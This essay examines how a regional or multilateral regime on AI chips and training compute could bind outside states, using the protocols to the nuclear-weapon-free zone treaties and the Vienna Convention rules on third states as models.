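# Binding Outside States to Respect a Regional or Multilateral Regime on AI Chips and Compute

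## Chip and compute controls, and the states outside them

Companies train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised processors or more, and some governments have begun to control who can buy those processors. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Researchers and some officials have proposed going further, with several states sharing rules on who may make, sell, own or use advanced chips, or on how much computing power anyone may put into a single model. Such a set of shared rules is a regime, and the states that accept it are its members. Some states would probably be outside any such regime, and a few of them would be powerful enough to make it fail.

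Suppose eight neighbouring states agree to ban AI training runs above a certain size on their territory. A ninth state, far away and much richer, has not joined, so it can undermine the ban in three ways without breaking any promise. Its chip companies can sell processors to a developer in a member state who intends to break the ban. Its data centres can run the training for that developer, whose engineers work remotely from the member state. Its government can also offer the poorest member a loan, a data centre or a defence deal in return for leaving the agreement.

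Could a state outside a regime on AI chips and compute promise to respect it, and would the promise hold? There is a precedent in the treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of whole regions. They come with protocols, separate agreements in which the nuclear powers can promise to respect a zone they do not belong to. No state has signed a similar agreement for AI. In what follows, an outside state is any state that is not a member of the regime, and an outside power is an outside state with enough chips, money or force to defeat the regime through its own actions. An undertaking is any promise by an outside state to respect the regime or not to undermine it, whether or not the promise is legally binding.

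### Why governments can control chips at all

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, counted over the whole run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP but did not limit their size. Advanced chips make such totals possible because they carry out a great many multiplications at the same time.

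A limit on chips is also, loosely, a limit on training, as a rough calculation shows. The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 40% of that peak. One H200 working for 100 days then contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time needs roughly 29,000 H200s. A developer could use twice as many chips and finish in half the time, but with only 300 chips the same run would last more than 26 years. The limit is loose because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations.

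Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the ones that AI developers buy, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest circuits. *Pax Silica*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls these machines a bottleneck. A government with leverage over any one of these companies has leverage over much of the world's chip supply. It has no comparable leverage over software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost.

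Chip controls are weaker after the first sale, though. Chips are small, and smugglers move them across borders. A developer who cannot import chips can also rent them in a foreign data centre, so only data crosses the border.

### Three kinds of regime and their outsiders

In a region that limits itself, neighbouring states accept rules on their own territory, such as a ban on training runs above a threshold or mandatory inspection of large data centres. These states would probably own few advanced chips to begin with, so they would give up little by accepting the rules. Having few chips also leaves them badly exposed to the United States, with its chip designers and huge cloud companies, and to China, with its own models and growing chip industry. A rich state with spare data centres nearby could also do a good deal of damage. This arrangement is the closest to the nuclear-weapon-free zones,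 since members restrict themselves and ask outsiders only not to undermine those restrictions.

A suppliers' group limits other states' access to chips. Its members, which make chips or chipmaking machines, agree on what they will not sell and to whom. An outside state with its own factories can fill the orders that members refuse, and one with ports or data centres can pass chips along or rent them out. The state that the group wants to keep from having chips is also an outsider. Asking it to respect the regime means asking it to help exclude itself, and it is hard to see why it would agree without getting something large in exchange.

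Several draft treaties propose some form of multilateral cap on training, under which states would agree that nobody trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP. If a hundred states join but the United States or China stays out, the largest runs will continue where they already take place. The outside power would defeat the cap by carrying on as before, without having to sell anything or pressure anyone. To be useful, an undertaking from that state would have to include a promise to stay under the cap, and a state willing to promise that has accepted most of what membership involves.

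### The American controls

Today's controls began as US law. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department started to require licences for sales to China of chips above a certain performance level and of much of the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so a factory in Taiwan may have to comply even though Taiwan's government has signed no agreement to follow them.

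In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend this approach to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. Close allies would have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced caps on the computing power they could import, and China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes would have stayed shut out. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. No foreign government had to agree to the rule or its withdrawal, which is a good reason not to call the American controls a regime in the sense used here.

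According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. This is a real case of the hosting problem from the example of the eight neighbours, with the roles changed. The chips are in another state, whose government may be happy to have the Chinese customers.

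Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same week that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also spoke of a "paucity of orders" for it, as the Chinese try to build their own chip industry, and guessed that they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, refusing to sell works for now. If the gap closes, China becomes a rival supplier rather than a customer others can turn away, and can sell to anyone the Americans refuse. Its attitude to other states' limits would then matter much more.

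### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The nearest thing to a shared regime is Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to protect the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, counts seven signatories to the founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano Royal Institute also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the states that formed the alliance. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, including the European Union, for which the Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

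Joining was easy partly because the founding text requires so little. In the copy that the Lithuanian government published, the signatories "believe in mobilizing" private industry and "support the promotion of" a trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors. A state could agree to both statements without changing what it sells.

A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat in San Francisco. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a State Department list reported in the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). These are the seven founders ITIF lists plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so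 most of the states that had signed the first declaration by August are missing from the second.

The ten governments agreed on a common framework for deciding what needs protection. It covers sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, components and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital systems that coordinate them. The signatories are to work together to protect both and to enforce their national policies more strongly. They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption across the economy, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience. According to one signatory, a central aim is to stop sensitive knowledge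 from leaking or changing hands without permission (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, 2026).

This looks like the beginnings of a suppliers' group. At least in the State Department's summary, it lacks the terms that would restrict sales: a list of chips that no member will sell, a list of buyers, or any kind of ceiling. Each government still applies its own export law, and the declaration encourages it to do so more firmly.

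Whether the declaration binds the ten in law depends on its wording. Treaties usually pass through several steps before they bind anyone. First, a state's representative signs the text, which approves it but normally does not yet commit the state to carry it out. The state later consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, in many countries only after a vote in parliament. The treaty's duties begin to apply when it enters into force, often once an agreed number of states have ratified it. However, states can agree that signature alone will bind them, so the label "declaration" does not show whether a text is binding.

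Judging by its wording, the San Francisco Declaration is most likely a political assurance rather than a treaty, meaning a promise between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding. The signatories "affirm" that protecting these technologies is a shared endeavour, and that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". Governments that intend to create legal duties usually write that each party "shall" do a specific thing by a specific date. The State Department described the result as "a working partnership with a common baseline", though Israel National News calls the declaration an "international agreement".

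Money might persuade outside states to cooperate where law does not bind them. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes two American offers. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids of up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama award. Panama is not among the ten signatories, but a government that wants to track sensitive shipments needs the help of states like Panama whether or not they join.

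Two other absences from the list matter more. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines used to produce them, did not sign in San Francisco. Both are outside states for the purposes of this declaration, and each could harm it more than most signatories could. Neither is hostile to the project, though. The European Union has signed the founding declaration, and the Elcano Royal Institute lists Taiwan as a guest of the group. Taipei or The Hague would therefore promise to respect the regime far more readily than Beijing would.

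China responded within a day. At a press briefing on 16 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said that states should not draw ideological lines in the field or form closed and exclusive small circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The official press was blunter. In Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), two commentators accused the ten signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and predicted that shutting China out would raise costs and deprive the signatories' own companies of a market. The declaration does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times points out, but China plainly took itself to be the target.

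### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have talked about AI throughout 2026, mostly about accidents and weapons. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel gives officials someone to call when a system goes wrong, but it doesn't limit what either side builds or buys.

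President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the San Francisco signing and three days after the new chip curbs. On the eve of the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI among Asia-Pacific economies. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, cited a risk analyst who saw room for a hotline on AI security. According to Bessent, the meeting produced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that the agreement was unrelated to the competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

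Chips remained in dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quoted George Chen, a consultant at the summit, who thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or semiconductor export controls. The two presidents also issued a joint declaration with President Putin on the same day. Its four points, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover United Nations reform, petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk, and none of them mentions AI.

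Other governments accepted in the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of 10 November that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of advanced AI alone. The Dutch government classifies the declaration as a "diplomatic statement" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), and the same label fits nearly everything governments have agreed with one another on the subject this year.

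As of December 2026, no binding multilateral regime on compute exists, and no outside state has promised to respect one. China has publicly opposed the only group that resembles one. The United States has had less occasion to state its position, because it leads that group and nobody has yet asked it to respect a limit that other states drew up. If a region adopted limits for itself, or if other states agreed to a training cap that the United States declined to join, the United States would be the most powerful outside state.

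## What nuclear powers promise to nuclear-weapon-free zones

Five treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones are in force, and more than a hundred states have ratified one of them. The five are the treaties of Tlatelolco (1967) for Latin America and the Caribbean, Rarotonga (1985) for the South Pacific, Bangkok (1995) for Southeast Asia, Pelindaba (1996) for Africa and Semipalatinsk (2006) for Central Asia.

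Neighbours can agree not to build nuclear weapons, but their agreement alone cannot stop a distant power from aiming missiles at them or offering one of them a missile base. Latin American governments saw this in October 1962, when the world learned that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba. A Brazilian foreign minister had proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone that year, and the crisis gave the idea momentum, according to Brazil's contribution to the United Nations' *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2025), a collection of governments' views.

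Tlatelolco's drafters therefore wrote a main treaty for the states of the region and separate protocols for outside states. The protocols are above all for the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ratification is voluntary, and a power that ratifies a protocol keeps its arsenal and accepts only the duties in that protocol, which are legally binding. The treaties for the four later zones use the same design, with changes.

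Tlatelolco also linked the two parts, which gave cautious members some protection. By default, the treaty would enter into force for a state only when every state in the region, every nuclear-weapon state and every outside state with territory there had ratified the relevant text. Any signatory could waive these conditions for itself, and Brazil credits this flexibility with letting states join at their own pace. Enough states waived the conditions for the treaty to enter into force in 1969. Without waivers, the zone could not have started before 1979, when the last of the five powers ratified.

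### The promises in Additional Protocol II

The model for all later promises is the *Additional Protocol II to the Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (1967), the Tlatelolco protocol for nuclear powers. The first three of its five short articles each contain a different promise.

Article 1 requires the powers to fully respect the region's "statute of denuclearization", meaning the rules that keep nuclear weapons out, "in all its express aims and provisions". It lists nothing that a power must do or avoid. The word "express" narrows the duty somewhat, since a power can refuse to respect an aim that other governments later read into the treaty.

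It is hard to say what would breach Article 1 without also breaching one of the next two. The best candidate is probably a power offering a poor member a loan to leave the zone, as in the example of the eight neighbours. If the member leaves by the treaty's own procedure, it violates nothing, so the power has not helped anyone violate the treaty, though it has still worked against the zone. Whether that counts as a failure to respect the treaty's aims is open to argument, and a government that wanted to rule out such offers would be wise to use clearer wording.

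In Article 2 of the protocol, the governments undertake "not to contribute in any way" to acts that violate Article 1 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*. Article 1 bars members from testing, using, making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and from receiving, storing, installing or deploying them, directly or through someone else. A power that put its own nuclear missiles in a member state would be contributing to that member's breach. If the treaty had bound Cuba and the protocol had bound the Soviet Union in 1962, the Soviet missile bases in Cuba would have violated both agreements.

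"In any way" is broad enough to cover sales, design help and probably money, but the article has limits. It covers only contributions to a violation of the treaty, so helping a state that has not joined breaks no promise. It also applies to acts in the territories that the treaty covers, which leaves room for argument about help that a member receives elsewhere. Finally, it binds governments, and nothing in the text clearly obliges them to stop a private company from contributing. That gap matters little for warheads, which companies cannot sell on their own account, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement on chips, which they do sell.

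In Article 3, the best-known part, the governments undertake not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's "Contracting Parties". Diplomats call this a negative security assurance because the power promises not to attack with them, rather than to help the other state defend itself. The promise doesn't cover conventional weapons. It covers only states for which the treaty is in force, so a government that used its right to wait for the outside powers had no assurance while it waited.

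The promise not to use nuclear weapons against zone members protects them from the nuclear power itself. The promise not to contribute to violations protects them from a neighbour that wants to cheat with the power's help. The promise to respect the zone covers whatever the drafters did not foresee, so it is the most ambitious of the three and the hardest to enforce.

The last two articles are procedural. The protocol lasts as long as the treaty and uses the treaty's definitions and its clauses on ratification, reservations and withdrawal. It takes effect for each power on the day that power deposits its ratification, so none can delay the others. The United Kingdom ratified in 1969 and the Soviet Union in 1979, so for nine years the zone had promises from only some of its potential attackers.

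### Outside states with land inside the zone

Some outside states govern territory in the region. France has Martinique and French Guiana, and the Netherlands has islands in the Caribbean. The neighbours are concerned about whether France will store warheads in Martinique, and a promise not to use nuclear weapons would not address that concern.

States that join the *Additional Protocol I to the Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* apply the treaty's main rules in any territory inside the zone for which they are responsible "de jure or de facto", that is, in law or merely in practice. Because the wording covers de facto responsibility, the protocol can apply to an island without settling who rightfully owns it. The main rules include Article 13, under which states accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that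 nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States have all ratified Protocol I to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. It applies to outside states responsible for territory in the zone, including the Netherlands, which has no nuclear weapons of its own. France has also ratified Protocol II. It must therefore keep nuclear weapons out of Martinique, as a member of the zone would, and must not use them against members such as Brazil, but it may keep them at home.

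### What the later zones changed

Nuclear testing was the main grievance in the South Pacific, and the Rarotonga treaty has a separate protocol in which the nuclear powers promise only not to test nuclear devices in the zone. African governments, who remembered French tests in the Algerian Sahara, wanted the same promise. In the *Protocol II To The African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty*, each party promises not to carry out nuclear tests in the zone or "assist or encourage" them, which also prohibits a power from helping someone else test there.

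The testing ban is the only promise in the set that required a nuclear power to stop something it was doing at the time. France was still testing nuclear weapons under its Polynesian atolls when the South Pacific states wrote their protocols in the 1980s. It carried out its last test in January 1996 and signed the protocols that March. China and the Soviet Union, which had their test sites elsewhere, had ratified in 1988.

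The protocols for all five zones prohibit nuclear powers from contributing to another state's breach, though summaries often omit this. A chart in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear-Weapons-Free Zones* (2015) lists the prohibition for Latin America, Southeast Asia and Central Asia, but lists only the testing ban for the other two zones. The South Pacific and African protocols also contain the prohibition, in a short article after the main promise. In both, it also covers breaches of the protocols themselves, so a nuclear power may not help another nuclear power break its promises.

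The zones also differ in whom or what the powers promise to spare. The assurances in the Rarotonga and Pelindaba protocols cover member states and territories in the zone for which another outside state has accepted the treaty's rules. The Central Asian protocol covers only the five members. Under the much broader Bangkok protocol, a power would promise not to use nuclear weapons against any member or anywhere within the zone, which includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones (the waters up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts).

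A promise not to use nuclear weapons anywhere in a zone covers far more than a promise not to use them against the zone's member states. Under the Bangkok protocol, a nuclear power could not fire a nuclear weapon at an enemy warship in the zone's waters, even if the ship came from another continent. The nuclear-weapon states also object to being barred from firing from inside the zone at targets outside it, according to the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*. These terms are a large part of why none of them has signed.

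### Who has signed and who has ratified

The UN page gives dates for the main protocols as of December 2020. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse 2026), a report from the research and dialogue group Open Nuclear Network, lists signatures and ratifications for every zone through April 2026 and shows the same pattern. The years below are for ratification unless the entry reads "signed only".

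| Protocol | China | France | Russia (earlier the Soviet Union) | United Kingdom | United States | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-use of nuclear weapons** | | | | | | |
| Tlatelolco, Additional Protocol II | 1974 | 1974 | 1979 | 1969 | 1971 | |
| Rarotonga, Protocol 2 | 1988 | 1996 | 1988 | 1997 | signed only (1996) | |
| Bangkok, Protocol | not signed | not signed | not signed | not signed | not signed | |
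| Pelindaba, Protocol I | 1997 | 1996 | 2011 | 2001 | signed only (1996) | |
| Central Asia, Protocol | 2015 | 2014 | 2015 | 2015 | signed only (2014) | |
| **No testing in the zone** | | | | | | |
| Rarotonga, Protocol 3 | ratified | ratified | ratified | ratified | signed only | |
| Pelindaba, Protocol II | ratified | ratified | ratified | ratified | signed only | |
| **Outside states with territory in the zone** | | | | | | |
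| Tlatelolco, Additional Protocol I | – | ratified | – | ratified | ratified | Netherlands: ratified |
| Rarotonga, Protocol 1 | – | ratified | – | ratified | signed only | |
| Pelindaba, Protocol III | – | ratified | – | – | – | Spain: not signed |

Other sources contradict two of these entries. Some older web pages still report that no nuclear-weapon state has ratified the Central Asian protocol, which was true for about six months, until France ratified it in November 2014. The UN page lists France as outside the third Pelindaba protocol, but Samuel and colleagues and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies both record a French ratification, so the UN page is very likely wrong.

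The five nuclear powers have made 17 of the 25 possible ratifications of protocols promising not to use nuclear weapons against the five zones. Five of the missing eight are for the Bangkok protocol, which none of the powers has ratified. The other three are for protocols that the United States signed between 1996 and 2014 but never ratified. Tlatelolco is the only zone with ratified promises from all five powers. China noted this in its May 2025 submission to the United Nations and urged the nuclear-weapon states to sign and ratify the remaining protocols. China itself has not signed the Bangkok protocol, although it has reportedly pledged to do so without reservations.

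The time nuclear powers took to ratify the protocols after signing them varied a good deal. Four powers ratified the Central Asian protocol within 16 months, while Russia took more than 14 years to ratify the African one.

### What recognition adds, and what a zone can do without it

When a nuclear power ratifies a zone's protocol, its promise not to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members gets most of the attention. Samuel and colleagues argue that the power also accepts the zone as a legitimate way for those states to arrange their security, and agrees to let a text that other governments wrote govern part of its own future conduct.

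A protocol matters mostly in later disputes, because it gives zone members a promise to cite. If a member objects to a nearby foreign base, the foreign power has to explain how its conduct fits the promise it made, whereas without a protocol the member could only ask it to change its conduct as a favour.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a worldwide ban, entered into force in 2021 and had 74 ratifications by April 2026, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The nuclear-weapon states do not accept that it binds them, yet all of them have signed protocols to four regional zones. Mongolia sought similar treatment as a single state but obtained only political statements from them. The powers seem more willing to recognise a limit when it applies to a defined group of neighbours and does not restrict the powers' own arsenals. In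 this respect, a multilateral cap on AI training would be more like the worldwide ban.

A zone can be useful to its members even when the nuclear powers do not recognise it. In several regions, officials consulted by Samuel and colleagues said the more immediate gain was that neighbours mistrust each other less and need not plan for each other's bombs. Southeast Asia is the clearest case. None of the five powers has signed its protocol, yet the region has stayed free of nuclear weapons since 1995. The one scare officials mentioned came around 2010, over Myanmar's possible interest in nuclear technology. Ratified protocols do not give a zone staff or money. Four powers have ratified the main African protocols, but the commission that oversees the African treaty is still short of both.

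This finding may be biased, because many of the people consulted work for the zones or represent their members. The members had also already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so it's difficult to tell how much the regional treaty added. Still, the argument seems plausible, because neighbours can resolve their fear of one another without help from outside states.

A region that limited compute would have less of this to rely on. No government was trying to sell nuclear weapons to Indonesia, but chip companies and cloud providers want customers everywhere, so an outside power could weaken a region's compute limit just by letting its companies sell there.

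### The new UN study

A new UN study should provide fresh evidence on the protocols. The General Assembly ordered the comprehensive study of the zones in December 2024, in resolution 79/241. The last such study dates from the 1970s, when Tlatelolco was the only zone. The resolution allowed for up to 25 experts, but the UN invited 15 because it was short of money, according to UNODA, its disarmament office. The group includes experts from China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, but none from the United States, the only nuclear power with protocols it has signed but not ratified.

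The experts were due to hold their third and last session in July 2026. As of early December, their study does not appear to have come out, so their conclusions on the protocols are still unknown.

In *Opening Remarks at Side Event*, delivered in May, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu (2026), described what the zones' members want from the study, including faster ratification by the nuclear-weapon states and continued talks about the reservations those states have attached. In its submission, Argentina goes further, urging the powers to withdraw the declarations setting out their own reading of the Tlatelolco protocols. Because the group includes experts from four of those powers, the study will probably endorse more dialogue without calling for any withdrawals.

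### Why the promise was cheap

Almost all the obligations in these protocols are duties to refrain from doing something. A government that has ratified Additional Protocol II can keep complying without spending money, hiring inspectors or passing another law. Only the territorial protocols require much positive action, and they apply to the few states with land in the zone. The testing ban would have constrained France while it still wanted to test, and France signed only after it had finished testing.

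The drafters also knew which states to ask for promises, because the NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and that list has not changed since the treaty entered into force in 1970. The list is incomplete, since India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons and none of them has joined a protocol. But a region that wanted promises from the main nuclear powers had to negotiate with only five governments. For a regime on AI compute, no treaty defines which states have enough chips to count as outside powers, and the answer could be different in three years.

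Those five governments own the weapons, and no warhead reaches another country unless someone in the owner's chain of command sends it there, so each government can keep its promise by not giving the order. Most advanced AI chips, by contrast, belong to companies, which buy, sell and rent them out every day. A government that promised to keep these chips from undermining a regime would have to regulate private business continuously.

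Geography did the most to make these promises acceptable to the nuclear powers. They had built their arsenals to deter one another, and their likely targets were in the northern hemisphere, far from Bolivia or Tonga. They had no plans to attack the states in these zones, so promising not to attack them with nuclear weapons limited their military freedom very little. Central Asia was a harder case because it borders both Russia and China, but it is landlocked, so the promise did not affect naval movements.

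Nuclear powers have not always bound themselves, even when they would give up little by doing so. The United States has left the South Pacific protocols unratified for thirty years, although Samuel and colleagues observe that ratifying them would have limited strategic drawbacks. In Southeast Asia, the protocol would restrict the nuclear powers more because their submarines and warships pass through the waters it covers, and none of them has joined it.

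## When a treaty can bind a state that has not joined it

None of the five nuclear powers has joined the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, and the zone's members can do little except keep asking. The members of a compute regime would face the same problem if an outside power declined to promise anything, and would want to know whether their treaty could bind that power anyway.

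A treaty can almost never bind a state that has not joined it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that is not a party to it (a "third state") unless that state consents. Judges and arbitrators applied this rule long before the Convention codified it. In 1928, for example, the arbitrator in a dispute over the island of Palmas held that Spain's treaties with other states could not take away whatever title the Netherlands had to the island.

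Members of the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the convention, disagreed about whether a treaty alone can give an outsider a right. They all agreed, however, that a treaty "never by its own force alone creates obligations for non-parties", according to the commentary to the Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). *Treaties and Third States* (1975), a journal article, describes the convention's text as a victory for the "rigid consensual position" over more flexible ideas. A second Vienna convention, concluded in 1986, applies the same principle to international organisations, as the commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* explains. A compute treaty therefore could not bind the European Union without its consent either.

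### How a third state accepts a duty

Under Article 35 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty provision creates a duty for a state that has not joined the treaty only if the parties intend it to do so and that state expressly accepts the duty in writing.

Take the eight neighbours that ban large training runs. Their treaty would need a clause addressed to outsiders, for instance that no state may rent out computing power for a run the treaty bans. If every clause is about what members must do, an outsider has nothing to accept. The ninth state would then have to write that it accepts the clause. Silence is not enough, and neither are ten years of keeping to the ban in practice. (A public declaration can sometimes bind the state that makes it, but on a different legal basis.)

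The International Law Commission's draft of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties required only that an outside state accept an obligation expressly. Governments added "in writing" when they negotiated the final text. The addition could matter because the United States and France never became parties to the convention. The consent rule applies to them anyway, as customary law, but it is less certain that the writing requirement does. Even so, a region would be unwise to rely on an American president's spoken assurance.

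A treaty can give outside states rights more easily than obligations. Under Article 36, an outside state is presumed to assent to a right unless it indicates otherwise, but if it uses the right, it must meet the conditions attached. The eight neighbours could therefore give every outside state the right to have its cloud companies operate in the region, on condition that it stops those companies from hosting banned runs elsewhere. This is as close as the convention comes to binding a state that has signed nothing, and the state can avoid the condition by not using the right.

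### The Free Zones case

The leading case on what a third state has accepted is about customs posts near Geneva. After the Napoleonic wars, treaties moved the French and Savoyard customs line back from the border, creating free zones so that the city could trade freely with the surrounding countryside. A century later, France wanted its customs officers at the border again. Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles (1919) described the old arrangements as out of date and left France and Switzerland to agree on new ones. France argued that the article had abolished the free zones.

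In *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles did not abolish the free customs zones. It added that, even if the article had done so, it would not bind Switzerland, which was not a party to the treaty, "except to the extent to which that country accepted it". The Swiss note of 5 May 1919 fixed that extent, agreeing to the article on the condition that this did not imply consent to abolishing the zones. France had sent a note with a different view two weeks later, but the Court held that this could not change the terms of Switzerland's acceptance. France had to move its customs line back.

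The Court had already decided the point by interpreting the article, so its ruling on third states was only a second reason. The Commission still used the case to illustrate the rule that became Article 35, and nobody seriously disputes that rule today.

An AI regime would run into the same problem with a partial acceptance. If the United States wrote to the members of a training cap accepting it "as regards commercial developers", its obligation would not cover military training runs. The members could not extend the obligation by replying that they understood the letter to cover every run. They would have to negotiate the wording of the letter as hard as they had negotiated their own treaty.

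### Changing the duty later

Once a third state has accepted a duty, Article 37 allows the duty to be revoked or modified only if both the treaty's parties and the third state consent, unless they had agreed otherwise. The Commission recognized that the third state, as well as the treaty's parties, might seek the change. An outside state that accepted a compute limit therefore could not cancel its acceptance just because a new government disliked the limit.

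The same rule prevents the members from tightening an outside state's duty without its consent. This is a problem for a regime on computing power, because a limit in FLOP goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the eight neighbours ban runs above 10^26 FLOP and the ninth state accepts a duty not to host them. Five years later, the neighbours lower their limit to 10^25. The ninth state's limit stays at 10^26, so one of its data centres can lawfully host a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that every member now bans.

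Drafters can deal with this through the exception for cases where the states "had otherwise agreed". The ninth state could agree in its acceptance that its duty changes whenever the members revise the limit. A powerful state would probably refuse to let eight other governments decide what it owes, but it might accept automatic updates if it could opt out of each one within, say, ninety days.

### Why a protocol is different

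The protocols to the nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties are separate treaties, and they bind only the states that ratify them. The United Kingdom has not joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco, but it is bound by Additional Protocol II because it ratified that protocol. Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply only if the Treaty of Tlatelolco itself imposed an obligation on nuclear powers and the United Kingdom had accepted that obligation in writing without ratifying the treaty.

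A protocol and consent under Article 35 have a similar legal basis. The Commission accepted that a third state's consent under Article 35 amounts to a second, "collateral" agreement with the treaty's parties, and that the duty rests on this agreement. The two differ more in practice. A protocol can have its own withdrawal clause, and Additional Protocol II uses the one in the main treaty, while a state that accepts a duty under Article 35 has no right of its own to withdraw unless it negotiates one. A cautious government would therefore prefer the protocol.

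A state that a protocol protects may have trouble invoking it if that state is not a party. Only nuclear powers have ratified Additional Protocol II, so Brazil, which the protocol protects, is not a party to it. If a nuclear power threatened Brazil, Brazil would have to argue that the protocol gives it a right as a third state under Article 36. This is a good argument because the protocol promises non-use against the treaty's "Contracting Parties", and Brazil is one of them. But the judges in the Free Zones case warned against lightly presuming that states meant to give an outsider a right rather than a benefit. A protocol on compute could remove the doubt with one sentence allowing any member of the regime to invoke it.

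### Other treaties an outsider can sign

An outside power could also make a separate treaty with each member. Each treaty could be tailored to the member, covering exports for a chip-making state, for example, or hosting for a state with many data centres. The process could also start with a single willing power. But eight members and three outside powers would need 24 treaties, whereas a single protocol would need only three ratifications. Each member could normally invoke only its own treaty, and an outside power could offer softer terms to whichever member most needed its money. The members could solve most of these problems by setting up an organisation with the legal capacity to make treaties, which could sign one agreement with each power on behalf of all eight.

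Members can also write a separate agreement that any outside state can join. The United States and Panama did this in 1977, when they agreed that the Panama Canal would be permanently neutral and attached a protocol open to all states. About forty have joined. Each promises to respect the canal's neutrality in peace and war and to ensure that ships on its register follow the rules.

The clause on ships is worth copying. Private companies own most merchant ships, as they own most advanced chips, yet the state that registers a ship has to answer for its conduct. A compute instrument could likewise make an outside state responsible for cloud companies incorporated under its law. This would close the gap that Additional Protocol II leaves for private companies. States had a clear reason to join the canal agreement, though, because their own ships needed safe passage. It is less obvious what an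 outside power would get from a region's limits on training.

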